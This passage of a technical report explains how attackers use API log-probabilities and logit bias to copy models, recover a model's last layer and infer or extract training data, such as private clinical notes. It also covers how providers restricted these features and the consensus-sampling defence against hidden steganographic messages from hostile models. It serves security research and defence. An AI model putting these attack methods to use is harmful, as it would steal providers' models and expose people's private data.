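Users who read the reasoning may notice the changes too. When Li and colleagues asked another model to judge samples of the altered reasoning, it rated 19% to 31% of them unnatural, depending on the test. They give no figure for the unaltered teacher, so it is unclear how much of this came from the defence. They report using 30 samples per test, but none of their four percentages corresponds to a whole number of samples out of 30. They also describe a rare failure in which the teacher mixed languages and wrote meaningless reasoning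 before giving the right answer.

Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who cleans up the text, for example by having another model rewrite the reasoning without the doubts and repeated checks. Jiang's students did about as well with paraphrased answers as with the originals, which suggests that rewriting would do little harm to the attacker's copy, though nobody has tried it on text from DOGe. The defence also has little effect if the provider already hides the reasoning, because it deliberately leaves the final answer unchanged.

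### What withholding log-probabilities adds

A company can train a useful student model on text alone, so withholding log-probabilities can make copying more expensive but can't prevent it. In tests by Fang and colleagues, full logits usually raised students' scores by no more than a few points. This suggests the extra cost may be small, but we can't tell from score differences how much more an attacker would have to spend to make up for the missing probabilities.

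Researchers could train the same student on increasing numbers of replies from one teacher, first with the text alone and then with the 20 log-probabilities per token that some APIs return. They could then compare how many replies the student needs in each case to reach the same score. If 150,000 replies without log-probabilities were as good as 100,000 with them, withholding them would raise the cost of collecting data by half. The difference would probably depend on the skill being copied and on whether the two models share a tokenizer.

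However much log-probabilities would help someone copy a model, withholding them affects only attackers who query the API themselves. A lab that buys saved conversations gets only what the original customers requested, which is usually text.

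## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Before suing a developer, a newspaper might use membership inference to check whether its articles were in the training data. Membership inference can also harm people. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on the notes of patients with one disease, anyone who can show that a person's notes were in the training data learns that person's diagnosis.

The confidence scores of 2016 classifiers often revealed whether an example was in the training data, but language models are harder to attack. Most of their training is pretraining on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Even with thousands of models to compare, researchers have identified the texts in that collection only moderately better than they would by guessing. Attacks can work much better on fine-tuned models, which have often been trained several times on a small set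 of texts.

### Why a high probability proves little

Training on a text makes the model give it a higher probability, because each step raises the logit of the token that comes next in the text. After one step on "The cat is on the roof", the three-token model would give "roof" slightly more than 9.0%. An attacker can therefore look for texts with unusually high probabilities.

The usual measure is the average loss, which for a text of T tokens is

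loss = −(1/T) × (sum of log p_t over all positions t)

where p_t is the probability the model gives to the token at position t, given the tokens before it. The simplest attack flags every text whose loss is below some threshold.

However, some texts are much more predictable than others, whether or not the model has seen them. Suppose a model gives a standard business letter it never trained on a loss of 1.5, because thousands of other letters use the same phrases. Training on a list of part numbers lowers the list's loss from 6.0 to 5.5. The simple attack would wrongly flag the letter and miss the list.

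Researchers have tried to correct for this without training any models of their own. The Zlib score divides a text's loss by its size after compression with zlib. Formulaic text compresses well, so the attack flags it only if its loss is especially low.

Another approach is to ignore the easy tokens. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the k% of tokens that the model found least likely, on the theory that a text the model has never seen will contain more surprises. Min-K%++ also allows for how uncertain the model was at each position. It gives each token the score

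s_t = (log p_t − μ_t) / σ_t

and averages the lowest k% of these scores. Here μ_t is the average log-probability of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, and σ_t is the standard deviation, weighted in the same way. In the three-token example μ is −0.832 and σ is 0.651, so "roof" scores −2.42 and "mat" scores +0.65. At a position where the model spread its probability evenly over many tokens, a probability of 9.0% would not count against the text, because μ would be low too.

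### Comparing models trained with and without the text

The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, measures how predictable a text is to models that have not seen it. The attacker trains a set of reference models with the same design as the target, on similar data. About half of them train on the text in question and half do not. The attacker computes the text's loss under every reference model and fits one bell curve to the losses from each half. The score is

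Λ = p_in(target's loss) / p_out(target's loss)

where p_in is the height of the curve for the models that trained on the text, and p_out is the height of the curve for those that did not. A ratio above 1 favours membership.

Suppose the losses average 2.95 for models trained with the text and 3.05 for models trained without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target's loss is 2.90, the likelihood ratio is about 55, which is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the same losses would give a ratio of only 1.3. The strength of the evidence depends on how large the effect of training on the text is compared with the random differences between models.

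Researchers usually report two measures of success. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other measure is the true-positive rate (the share of training texts the attack catches) at a fixed, low false-positive rate (the share of outside texts it wrongly flags), such as 0.1%. The second measure is more useful to anyone acting on individual results, because an attack can have a respectable AUC even if it can't identify any single text with confidence.

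### LiRA on models with up to a billion parameters

LiRA requires the attacker to train dozens of models to attack one, so researchers had tried it only on small models and datasets. Nobody knew whether membership inference had worked poorly on large language models because the attacks were weak or because the models' outputs didn't reveal membership. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). The models followed the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and were trained on C4, a public collection of web pages.

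Each experiment used a pool of texts twice the size of the training set, and every model was trained on a random half of it. Each text was therefore in the training data of about half the models, so a single set of reference models could score the whole pool. Each attack used 128 reference models, since doubling the number to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. Training a model with a billion parameters took 20.4 billion tokens, so training 128 of them would take about 2.6 trillion.

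The attacker in the test knew the target model's design, its training method and the pool that its training data came from. Real attackers seldom know all three, so the test made the attack easier than it would usually be.

Hayes and colleagues first trained each model for one epoch (one pass over its data) with about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from a well-known rule for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of computing.

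| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

All the models leaked some information about their training data, but none reached an AUC of 0.7. The researchers had expected similar results at every size and could not fully explain the drop at 489 million parameters. When they trained every size on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were consistently easier to attack. In the table, larger models also had more training data, which may have offset the effect of size.

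Commercial models are far larger than these, and their developers train them on far more data. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger at that scale.

Repeating the training data made a much bigger difference:

| Model | Training texts | Epochs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million parameters | 2.2 million | 1 | 0.620 |
| 44 million parameters | 1.1 million | 2 | 0.744 |
| 140 million parameters | 7 million | 1 | 0.573 |
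| 140 million parameters | 7 million | 10 | 0.797 |
| 140 million parameters | 524,000 | 1 | 0.604 |
| 140 million parameters | 524,000 | 2 | 0.864 |
| 140 million parameters | 524,000 | 3 | 0.944 |
| 140 million parameters | 524,000 | 13 or more | close to 1 |

The first two rows use the same amount of training, but in the second the model sees each text twice. The 140-million-parameter model scores lower after one epoch here than in the earlier table, probably because the learning rate was different. A higher AUC did not always help an attacker who needed to be sure, because at the lowest false-positive rates the attack sometimes caught fewer training texts after later epochs than after earlier ones.

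The texts that were easiest to detect tended to be long, contain unusual words and appear late in training, so the model had less time to forget them. Removing near-duplicates from C4 lowered the AUC only from 0.683 to 0.680, but this removed only about 4% of the texts.

Results for individual texts were unstable. A LiRA score can be converted to a probability of membership, with a likelihood ratio of 1 corresponding to 50%. For texts that were in the training data, this probability averaged only 54%. It also varied between target models whose training data included the text, typically with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The same text could therefore look like a member in one training run and a non-member in the next, even though only the random order of the data and the choice of other texts had changed.

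### How many flagged texts are really members

An attacker also has to consider how many of the candidate texts are likely to be members in the first place. Suppose someone checks 10,000 texts, of which 1% were in the training data, using an attack with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack catches 5 of the 100 members. It also flags about 10 of the 9,900 other texts, so only about a third of the flagged texts are members. In general, if a share m of the candidates are members, the share of flagged texts that are members is

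(m × TPR) / (m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. If half the candidates had been members, as in most experiments, the same attack would have been right 98% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter model were members. The pool contained about 7 million members and 7 million non-members, so a threshold that flags those 1,000 texts has a true-positive rate of about 0.010% and a false-positive rate of about 0.004%. If only 1% of the texts in the pool were members, the same rates would mean that about one flagged text in forty was a member.

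The attacker also has to choose the threshold without knowing which texts the target trained on. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) tested LiRA under this restriction, with members making up at most 10% of the candidates. The targets were classifiers of images and shopping records, not language models, and most of the classifiers were trained with standard precautions against overfitting.

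When the attacker set the threshold using reference models alone, the false-positive rate on the target often differed from the intended one. The share of flagged records that were members often fell from nearly 100% to much less. Repeating the attack with different random seeds also produced very different lists of flagged records at the strictest thresholds, although the overall ranking was more stable.

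### Benchmarks that differed in date or topic

Several earlier studies had used simple scores without reference models and reported AUCs of around 0.8 on pretrained language models. Hayes and colleagues attribute such results to the way researchers chose their test texts. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers treated texts from before a model's training as members and later texts as non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia text dated before 2017 and its non-members from text dated after 2023.

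If a benchmark's members and non-members come from different periods, they will mention different people, products and events. A classifier that only counts words, without querying the model, can then separate them almost perfectly. The model will also give lower probabilities to text about events after its training, so an attacker's score can separate the two groups even if it cannot detect membership. A difference in topic has the same effect. If the members are all encyclopedia articles and the non-members are all forum posts, an attack can succeed by recognising encyclopedia articles.

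Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a benchmark that removes these clues. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published all the training data, so they could check membership directly. Within each type of text, they matched members and non-members on wording, length and, where available, date and quality. A word-counting classifier they trained on the matched texts did no better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.50.

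A supposed non-member isn't really new to the model if it shares most of its sentences with a text in the training data. Shi and colleagues therefore also rejected any non-member if at least 20% of its 13-grams (sequences of 13 consecutive tokens) appeared in the training data. An earlier benchmark, MIMIR, had set this limit at 80%.

The table gives the average AUC over four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Mid-training is a later stage that uses smaller, higher-quality datasets, and post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and answer questions.

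| Score | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest scores, was the best of the 15 that needed no labelled examples. Min-K%++ did worse than the plain loss, although it uses much more information. Three attacks trained on labelled members and non-members did no better than Zlib on average, and they did worse on a different type of text from their training examples.

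The high figures for mid-training come from the type of data rather than the training stage. Collections of mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, more than the gap between guessing and the best average result.

Someone with many texts from the same source can combine weak evidence from each. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) pool the scores of individual paragraphs to test whole documents or datasets. If a score has an AUC of 0.55 on single paragraphs, averaging it over 100 paragraphs would raise the AUC to about 0.90, assuming the scores follow bell curves and the paragraphs are independent. In practice, paragraphs from one document resemble each other, so the gain would be smaller.

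Pooling also adds up the effects of any difference in date or topic between the suspected texts and the comparison texts, so a slight mismatch could look like overwhelming evidence. A newspaper testing its own articles would need comparison articles that the developer could not have trained on but that otherwise resemble them. Unpublished drafts from the same period would be better than articles from a later year.

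### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning helps an attacker in two ways. First, the training set is small and the developer often trains on it several times, and repetition helped attacks a lot even in the pretraining experiments. Second, the attacker can often get the base model (the model before fine-tuning) and use it as a reference instead of training one. If the fine-tuned model gives a text a much higher probability than the base model does, fine-tuning must have caused the difference.

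Fine-tuning could raise a text's probability even if the model hasn't memorised it, since a model fine-tuned on news will get better at predicting all news articles. Ilić and colleagues try to separate this general improvement from memorisation by looking only at "error positions", where the fine-tuned model's most likely token is not the one in the text. At each error position, they subtract the base model's log-probability for the actual token from the fine-tuned model's. Their score is the total increase divided by the total decrease. If a text has three error positions, with changes of +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

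GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, was fine-tuned for three epochs on each of three datasets. The attack was then tested on 10,000 texts from the fine-tuning data (members) and 10,000 texts outside it (non-members), all 128 tokens long.

| Dataset | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Members caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (short news items) | 0.950 | 39.4% | 9.8% |
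| WikiText-103 (encyclopedia articles) | 0.984 | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| XSum (news articles) | 0.993 | 82.6% | 33.1% |

The best earlier attack, run under the same conditions, identified 17.5% of the WikiText members at a 1% false-positive rate and 1.8% at a 0.1% rate. If 1% of candidates were members, about half of the AG News texts flagged at the 0.1% rate would be members, as would 77% of the XSum texts. The results at the 0.1% rate are less precise than they look, because 0.1% of 10,000 non-members is only ten texts.

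The fine-tuning method also affects how many members an attack catches. Ilić and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which takes less compute. The table shows the percentage of XSum members caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

For GPT-2 fine-tuned with LoRA, the attack barely beat guessing, which would catch 1% of the members. But LoRA does not always protect the data so well. On AG News, the attack caught 46.7% of the members for a Llama 2 model fine-tuned with LoRA.

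*What Hard Tokens Reveal*, by Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), describes a similar attack. It selects the tokens to which the fine-tuned model gives the lowest probabilities. The score is the fraction of these tokens to which the base model gives an even lower probability. If the base model's probability is lower for 16 of 20 tokens, the score is 0.8, regardless of how much lower it is.

Jawad and colleagues tested this on two collections of clinical notes, one of them synthetic (Asclepius). Half of each collection were members, meaning notes that were in the training data. "Caught" is the share of members correctly identified at a 1% false positive rate.

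| Fine-tuned model | Clinical Notes, AUC | Clinical Notes, caught | Asclepius, AUC | Asclepius, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.698 | 5.2% | 0.568 | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.884 | 38.4% | 0.731 | 4.8% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.866 | 42.5% | 0.735 | 8.2% |

On the Clinical Notes, the average loss alone identified 31.5% of the members for the LLaMA model, so most of the leak could be detected without a base model or a more complex score. Jawad and colleagues also tested Wikipedia text and IMDB film reviews, where the AUCs for the two newer models ranged from 0.862 to 0.947. On the film reviews, an older method that compares the target and base models' probabilities for the whole text did slightly better than theirs.

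GPT-2 leaked far more in one paper than in the other, so a company can't infer from one published figure how exposed its own fine-tuning data is. Because the papers used different datasets, their results don't show which attack is better.

A developer can also reduce the leak during training. Jawad and colleagues examine DP-SGD, which limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to each update. This gives a mathematical bound on what any attacker can learn, whatever the API returns. Jebreel and Sánchez point out that DP-SGD makes training slower and the model less accurate.

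### Recovering the fine-tuning data itself

A more ambitious attacker might want to obtain the fine-tuning texts instead of testing ones they already have. Companies often fine-tune on pairs of instructions and responses, such as a description of symptoms and a doctor's diagnosis, and may have paid experts to write them. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Li and Wang, 2025) studies an attacker who wants one half of a pair and knows all, 75%, 50% or 25% of the other half.

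The attacker could send the instruction and hope that the model repeats the response from its training data. But the model often picks a different token from the original early on, and the text after that tends to differ too.

Li and Wang use the log-probabilities of the generated tokens to find where a fine-tuned model's output may have diverged from the original text. They then compare alternative continuations from the fine-tuned model with those from a base model. A continuation is more likely to come from the fine-tuning data if the fine-tuned model assigns high probability to it and it differs from what the base model would write. The attack works best with the exact base model, but it also works with another model of reasonable quality.

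Li and Wang report that this reconstructed the missing half 9.96% better on average than sending the instruction alone. When they used the recovered pairs to train a new model, the improvement was 9.41%. These gains are modest, so an attacker who had only text would lose some accuracy but could still carry out the basic attack. The results apply only to models whose developers fine-tuned all the weights, since Li and Wang did not study LoRA.

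### What access the attacks need

Most of these attacks need scoring access, because the attacker already has a text and needs the probability the model assigns to it. The differences between the attacks matter when a provider offers only some kinds of log-probability.

| Attack | What the attacker needs from the target | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, Zlib, Min-K% | Log-probability of each token in a supplied text | – |
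| Min-K%++ | Full output vector at each position in a supplied text | – |
| LiRA | Log-probability of each token in a supplied text | Dozens of reference models and similar training data |
| Ilić and colleagues | Log-probability of each token in a supplied text, and the most likely token at each position | The base model or a similar one |
| Jawad and colleagues | Log-probability of each token in a supplied text | The base model or a similar one |
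| Li and Wang | Log-probabilities of generated tokens | A base model and part of the original pair |

With scoring access, an attacker can measure a text's token probabilities in one query. Without it, an attacker who measures one token at a time with logit bias needs at least 400 queries for the average C4 text. That is practical for a few disputed articles but not for millions of candidates.

If the API returns a top-20 list but has no logit bias, the attacker can read log-probabilities only for tokens on the list. The missing tokens are the least likely ones, which both Min-K% and the method of Jawad and colleagues rely on. Ilić and colleagues' method would lose fewer tokens, since the right token at an error position may still be among the top 20.

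### Attacks without log-probabilities

Label-only attacks use a model's final answer but not its probabilities. They worked against the classifiers of 2016, though less well than attacks that used the probabilities. For a language model, the equivalent of the label is the generated text.

An attacker can give the model the start of a text and see whether it produces the rest. Reproducing a long, unusual passage word for word is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, but most training texts never reappear this way. Hayes and colleagues tested the 713 members that LiRA had correctly ranked among its top 1,000, giving the model 50 tokens of each text and measuring the probability of the next 50. Even for the easiest text, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the right continuation. LiRA had detected a change in probability that was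 far too small to show up in the output.

An attacker without access to log-probabilities could estimate each token's probability by repeated sampling. With 1,000 draws at each position, a 400-token text would take 400,000 queries, and the attacker would still miss most of the unlikely tokens, which carry much of the evidence. Giving partial credit when the model produces a word with a similar meaning makes each draw more informative, but meaning is only a rough guide to probability. Even full log-probabilities give a weak signal for pretraining data, so little would remain after these losses. Label-only attacks are more likely to work against fine-tuned models, judging by Li and Wang's basic attack.

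A model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can provide evidence without any queries to the model. Developers usually build the tokenizer's vocabulary by counting which pieces of text occur together most often in a large sample and merging them into tokens, and many publish the vocabulary. If it has a single token for an obscure username that appears mainly on one website, the sample probably included that website. An attacker can also build tokenizers with and without a particular dataset and compare them with the published one. LiRA uses the same idea, but building a tokenizer takes far less compute than training a language model.

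This kind of attack can point to a large dataset but usually not to a single article, because one article hardly changes the counts. The evidence is also indirect, since a developer may build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. Restricting log-probabilities does not stop the attack. To do that, the provider would have to keep the vocabulary secret, which would make it harder for customers to count tokens and predict their bills.

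## How providers restricted log-probabilities and logit bias

OpenAI has cut back access to log-probabilities in three stages since 2023. It stopped returning them for text that the caller supplies, then stopped logit bias from changing the values it returned, and then left them out of its reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as its most intelligent model, returns none. Only the second change has a confirmed link to an attack. Even after that change, an attacker can use logit bias to recover a model's logits without log-probabilities, but this takes about 15 times as many queries.

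### Scoring access and logit bias

Until 2023, callers could get log-probabilities for their own text by requesting them with the `echo` setting. OpenAI then banned the combination but still allowed each setting alone, according to Carlini and colleagues. Callers could no longer score a text directly, but they could still score it one token at a time with logit bias, which was slower and more expensive.

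Carlini and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, describe the ban as a common type of security measure. They quote no explanation from the company, so its motive remains an inference.

OpenAI then extended log-probabilities to Chat Completions, its interface for chat models, on 15 December 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026). This exposed those models to the cheap version of the last-layer attack, which needs log-probabilities and logit bias together.

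OpenAI introduced the second restriction in March 2024. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that logit bias still affected which token the model produced but no longer affected the log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues confirm that OpenAI made this change after they disclosed their attack. The exact date, 3 March, comes from the customer's report, because the changelog entries for that month don't mention the change.

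In the three-token example, a bias of 5 on "roof" used to give it a log-probability of −0.066, which the caller could convert back to the original log-probability. After the change, the API still picks "roof" almost every time, but the top two log-probabilities it returns remain −0.408 for "mat" and −1.408 for "sofa".

This would achieve little if the reply also included the original log-probability of the generated token, because a caller could force any token with logit bias and read its value in a single query. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI hides the value when the generated token is not among the 20 most likely, which would prevent this.

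### Reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. According to the same forum reply, no reasoning model since then has returned log-probabilities.

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, partly restored access to log-probabilities because callers could turn off its reasoning by setting "reasoning effort" to "none". According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return them only with that setting, while earlier GPT-5 models reject any request for them.

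In 2026, some requests to GPT-5.2 began to fail, and customers asked in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* whether OpenAI had withdrawn log-probabilities from the model. One customer tested four models and found that all of them still returned the log-probability of the generated token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives per position, but requests for two or more failed on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4.

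The failures were probably a fault rather than a new policy, because the API returned an internal server error instead of the explicit refusal it normally gives when a model doesn't support log-probabilities. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 now worked with 20 alternatives, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. In September 2026, OpenAI's guide still listed log-probabilities as available on GPT-5.2 with reasoning off.

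For the GPT-6 models, access again depends on whether the caller can turn reasoning off:

| OpenAI model | Released | Can reasoning be turned off? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | No | None |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | No | None |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Yes | Apparently with reasoning off |
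| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | No | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | Yes | Apparently with reasoning off |

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states in its release entry for Astra that the model does not support log-probabilities. The rows marked "apparently" are based on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove log-probabilities from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none". This implies that log-probabilities work with reasoning off, but the guide does not confirm it, and it does not mention logit bias.

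OpenAI gives no reason for these limits in either document, so the three explanations here are guesses. It may want to make distillation harder, since even a short list of log-probabilities can help a student model. It withdrew temperature and another sampling control at the same time, so it may have been removing most of the settings related to how the model picks tokens. It may also have decided that log-probabilities would be less useful as a measure of confidence after reasoning, because a model that has just reasoned to answer B will usually give "B" a probability close to 100%, even if the reasoning was wrong.

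### Google, xAI and open models

Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable to the last-layer attack, and Google changed its API after the disclosure. Carlini and colleagues write that both companies adopted measures like those proposed in the paper, but do not specify which ones Google chose.

In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a later thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The reply was that this interface did not support them yet. That sounds like an unfinished feature rather than a security measure, and the thread does not show what Google's native interface returned.

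xAI was still returning log-probabilities in the summer of 2025. Chauvin and colleagues asked the company that summer about a suspected change to a model, which they could only have detected from its log-probabilities.

Providers can't restrict anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. Such users can get the full output vector, score any text, apply any bias and read the last layer directly from the model's files. OpenAI has published open-weight reasoning models, including the two gpt-oss-safeguard models in October 2025. Users can get log-probabilities from these models too, so reasoning is not a technical obstacle to providing them. The program has to compute the probabilities anyway to choose each token.

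When a company fine-tunes an open model on private data and offers it only through an API, the model's last layer may be close to one that is already public. Log-probabilities could still reveal which texts the company used for fine-tuning.

### Recovering logits from logit bias alone

Carlini and colleagues first measured logits one token at a time, adjusting each token's bias at temperature zero until the output changed. This took about ten queries per logit and was accurate to only about two decimal digits.

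They did better by biasing many tokens at once. Suppose the caller adds 2 to both "sofa" and "roof" in the three-token example. The totals are 2 for "mat", 3 for "sofa" and 2 for "roof", so the API returns "sofa". From this one reply, the caller learns that the logit of "sofa" is less than 2 below that of "mat" and higher than that of "roof".

With 300 biased tokens, each reply gives 300 comparisons of this kind. The attacker keeps an upper and a lower limit for every logit and uses the comparisons to narrow the range between them. In the first version of this method, the attacker sets each bias according to the middle of that token's range. But tokens with wide ranges then win too often, and the attacker learns little from a predictable reply. In the best version, the attacker chooses biases that give the tokens more equal chances of winning.

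| Method | Log-probabilities needed | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference token | Top 5 | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| One token at a time | None | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Many tokens, biases based on the middle of each range | None | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| Many tokens, more equal chances of winning | None | 3.7 | 18.0 |

An attacker can't improve on this by much. A reply that could be any of 301 tokens contains at most 8.2 bits of information, so recovering a logit to 18 bits of precision takes at least 2.2 queries on average. Carlini and colleagues calculate that their best method is within a factor of two of the optimum.

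To find the width of a model with 4,096 dimensions, an attacker needs slightly more than 4,096 logits for each of slightly more than 4,096 prompts, or about 16.8 million logits. That takes about 4.2 million queries with the top five log-probabilities and 62 million with logit bias alone. At $5 per million queries, the price would rise from $21 to $310. A competitor could easily afford that, although 62 million queries would be harder to hide and could run into rate limits.

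### Defences against recovering the last layer

Carlini and colleagues discuss several ways to stop the attack or make it more expensive. The surest API change is to remove logit bias, which blocks every version of the attack in the table. Developers would then lose a way to restrict output to a set of permitted words, and researchers who use logit bias to imitate the effects of fine-tuning would need another method.

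Even if a provider removed logit bias, other settings might still leak logits. Temperature is one example, since a high temperature makes unlikely tokens appear more often. Ellis and colleagues' NightVision method also works without logit bias, though it is much less accurate and far more expensive.

A provider could instead offer a block-list, which lets callers ban tokens but not favour them. Developers could still exclude unwanted words. Carlini and colleagues write that this would prevent their attack, but that depends on how the API calculates log-probabilities. If it recalculates them after the ban, the probabilities of all the other tokens rise, and the size of the rise reveals the probability of the banned token. If y is the top token's log-probability before the ban and y′ after it, the banned token's probability is

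p = 1 − exp(y − y′)

In the three-token example, banning "roof" raises the log-probability of "mat" from −0.408 to −0.313, which gives the correct probability of 9.0% for "roof". This works the same way as lowering a logit by 1 and is just as imprecise for rare tokens. To prevent it, the provider would have to return the log-probabilities from before the ban.

A long block-list could leak information even without log-probabilities. At temperature zero, a caller could ban the most likely token, then the next, and so on, until they had ranked the whole vocabulary. Finlayson and colleagues found the width of Pythia 70M from such rankings. Limiting the block-list to a few hundred tokens would prevent this for most models.

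Providers can also allow log-probabilities or logit bias in a request, but not both. This blocks the method that uses a reference token but leaves the slower methods available. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack is ten times cheaper with both features. OpenAI's change of March 2024 has much the same effect, except that customers can still use both features in one request. Under either rule, developers can no longer limit the model to a few answers and read each answer's probability from the list of top log-probabilities.

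Adding noise to the logits would hide the sudden drop in singular values that reveals the model's width. But if the API adds new noise to every reply, an attacker can repeat each query and average the results. A hundred repetitions reduce the noise to a tenth. The provider could prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same prompt. Either way, honest users get less accurate probabilities, and enough noise to stop a patient attacker could make those probabilities useless.

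Rate limits would keep an attacker from learning as many logits for one prompt as the model has dimensions. If a model has 4,096 dimensions and each query reveals five logits, the provider would have to stop each prompt at about 800 queries. Because the limit could reveal the number of dimensions, the provider might set one low limit for all its models. It would also have to track prompts across all customers, because an attacker could divide the queries among many accounts. The distillation campaigns against Claude used about 24,000 accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn that such tracking could put customers' privacy at risk.

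The provider could also look for suspicious patterns in the queries. This would leave the API unchanged for ordinary customers, but Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers have often evaded such detectors.

The remaining defences change the model. A provider could stop the logits from revealing the model's width by splitting the last layer in two, with a nonlinear function between the parts and an intermediate vector longer than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, an ordinary last layer has about 410 million weights. The second part of the split layer would need more than 10 billion, so the model would use much more memory and computation for every token.

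An easier defense is to make the model look wider than it is. The provider adds extra columns to the last layer and multiplies them by random numbers small enough to have little effect on the output but large enough to look like real dimensions. Carlini and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024. The defense needs no retraining, and customers keep both log-probabilities and logit bias. But because the numbers are random, an attacker could again repeat the queries and average the results, which would shrink the false dimensions and leave the real ones unchanged. Carlini and colleagues do not report testing the defense against averaging.

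### What customers lost

The developer who started the thread on GPT-5 had been using log-probabilities to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents. After moving from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, which did not support log-probabilities, the developer asked for another way to measure confidence. The reply did not offer one.

Turning reasoning off does not always make log-probabilities available. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a customer classifying text wanted a log-probability for each label. GPT-5.1 returned nine log-probabilities for an ordinary reply but none when the customer required a fixed format. The older GPT-4.1 returned them in both cases. This is one customer's test, and the missing values may be a bug.

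Customers can stay with an older model or run an open one, but may get worse answers. They can also send the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. If the model gives an answer 90% of the time, 100 repetitions will measure that rate to within about three percentage points, at 100 times the price.

Researchers who compare models can no longer run multiple-choice tests on OpenAI's models in the usual way, which requires log-probabilities for answers the researchers supply. They can ask the model to write its choice instead, but the result then also depends on how well the model follows instructions.

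The restrictions also make it harder for customers to check whether a provider has changed a model without telling them. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap test for this, but it needs log-probabilities, so customers can't use it to monitor GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't return them. Methods that use only text cost far more.

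## Consensus sampling, a safety scheme that needs the probabilities

Output probabilities can also make a model's answers safer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes an algorithm that draws an answer from one of several models and then checks how probable the answer is under each of them. If too few of the models could plausibly have produced it, the algorithm rejects the answer, and after enough rejections it returns nothing.

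The algorithm targets harms that nobody can find by examining the output. Generated code could contain a subtle vulnerability, or an ordinary-looking image could contain a hidden message, a technique called steganography. A hostile developer could replace the random choice of each token with a choice based on a secret key and a message, so that anyone with the key could read the message. In some of these schemes, the outputs follow the model's usual distribution when averaged over all possible keys. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that no inspector, human or AI, can reliably detect such messages without the key.

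However, hiding a message restricts what the model can produce. For a particular key and message, a hostile model gives high probability to the few images that encode the message, while an ordinary model gives each of them a tiny probability, as it does any specific image. Comparing the two probabilities can therefore expose the hidden message even though the image looks normal.

### The algorithm

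The operator chooses the number of models k, the number s that they assume are safe, and the maximum number of attempts R. They don't need to know which models are the safe ones. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate a complete answer.
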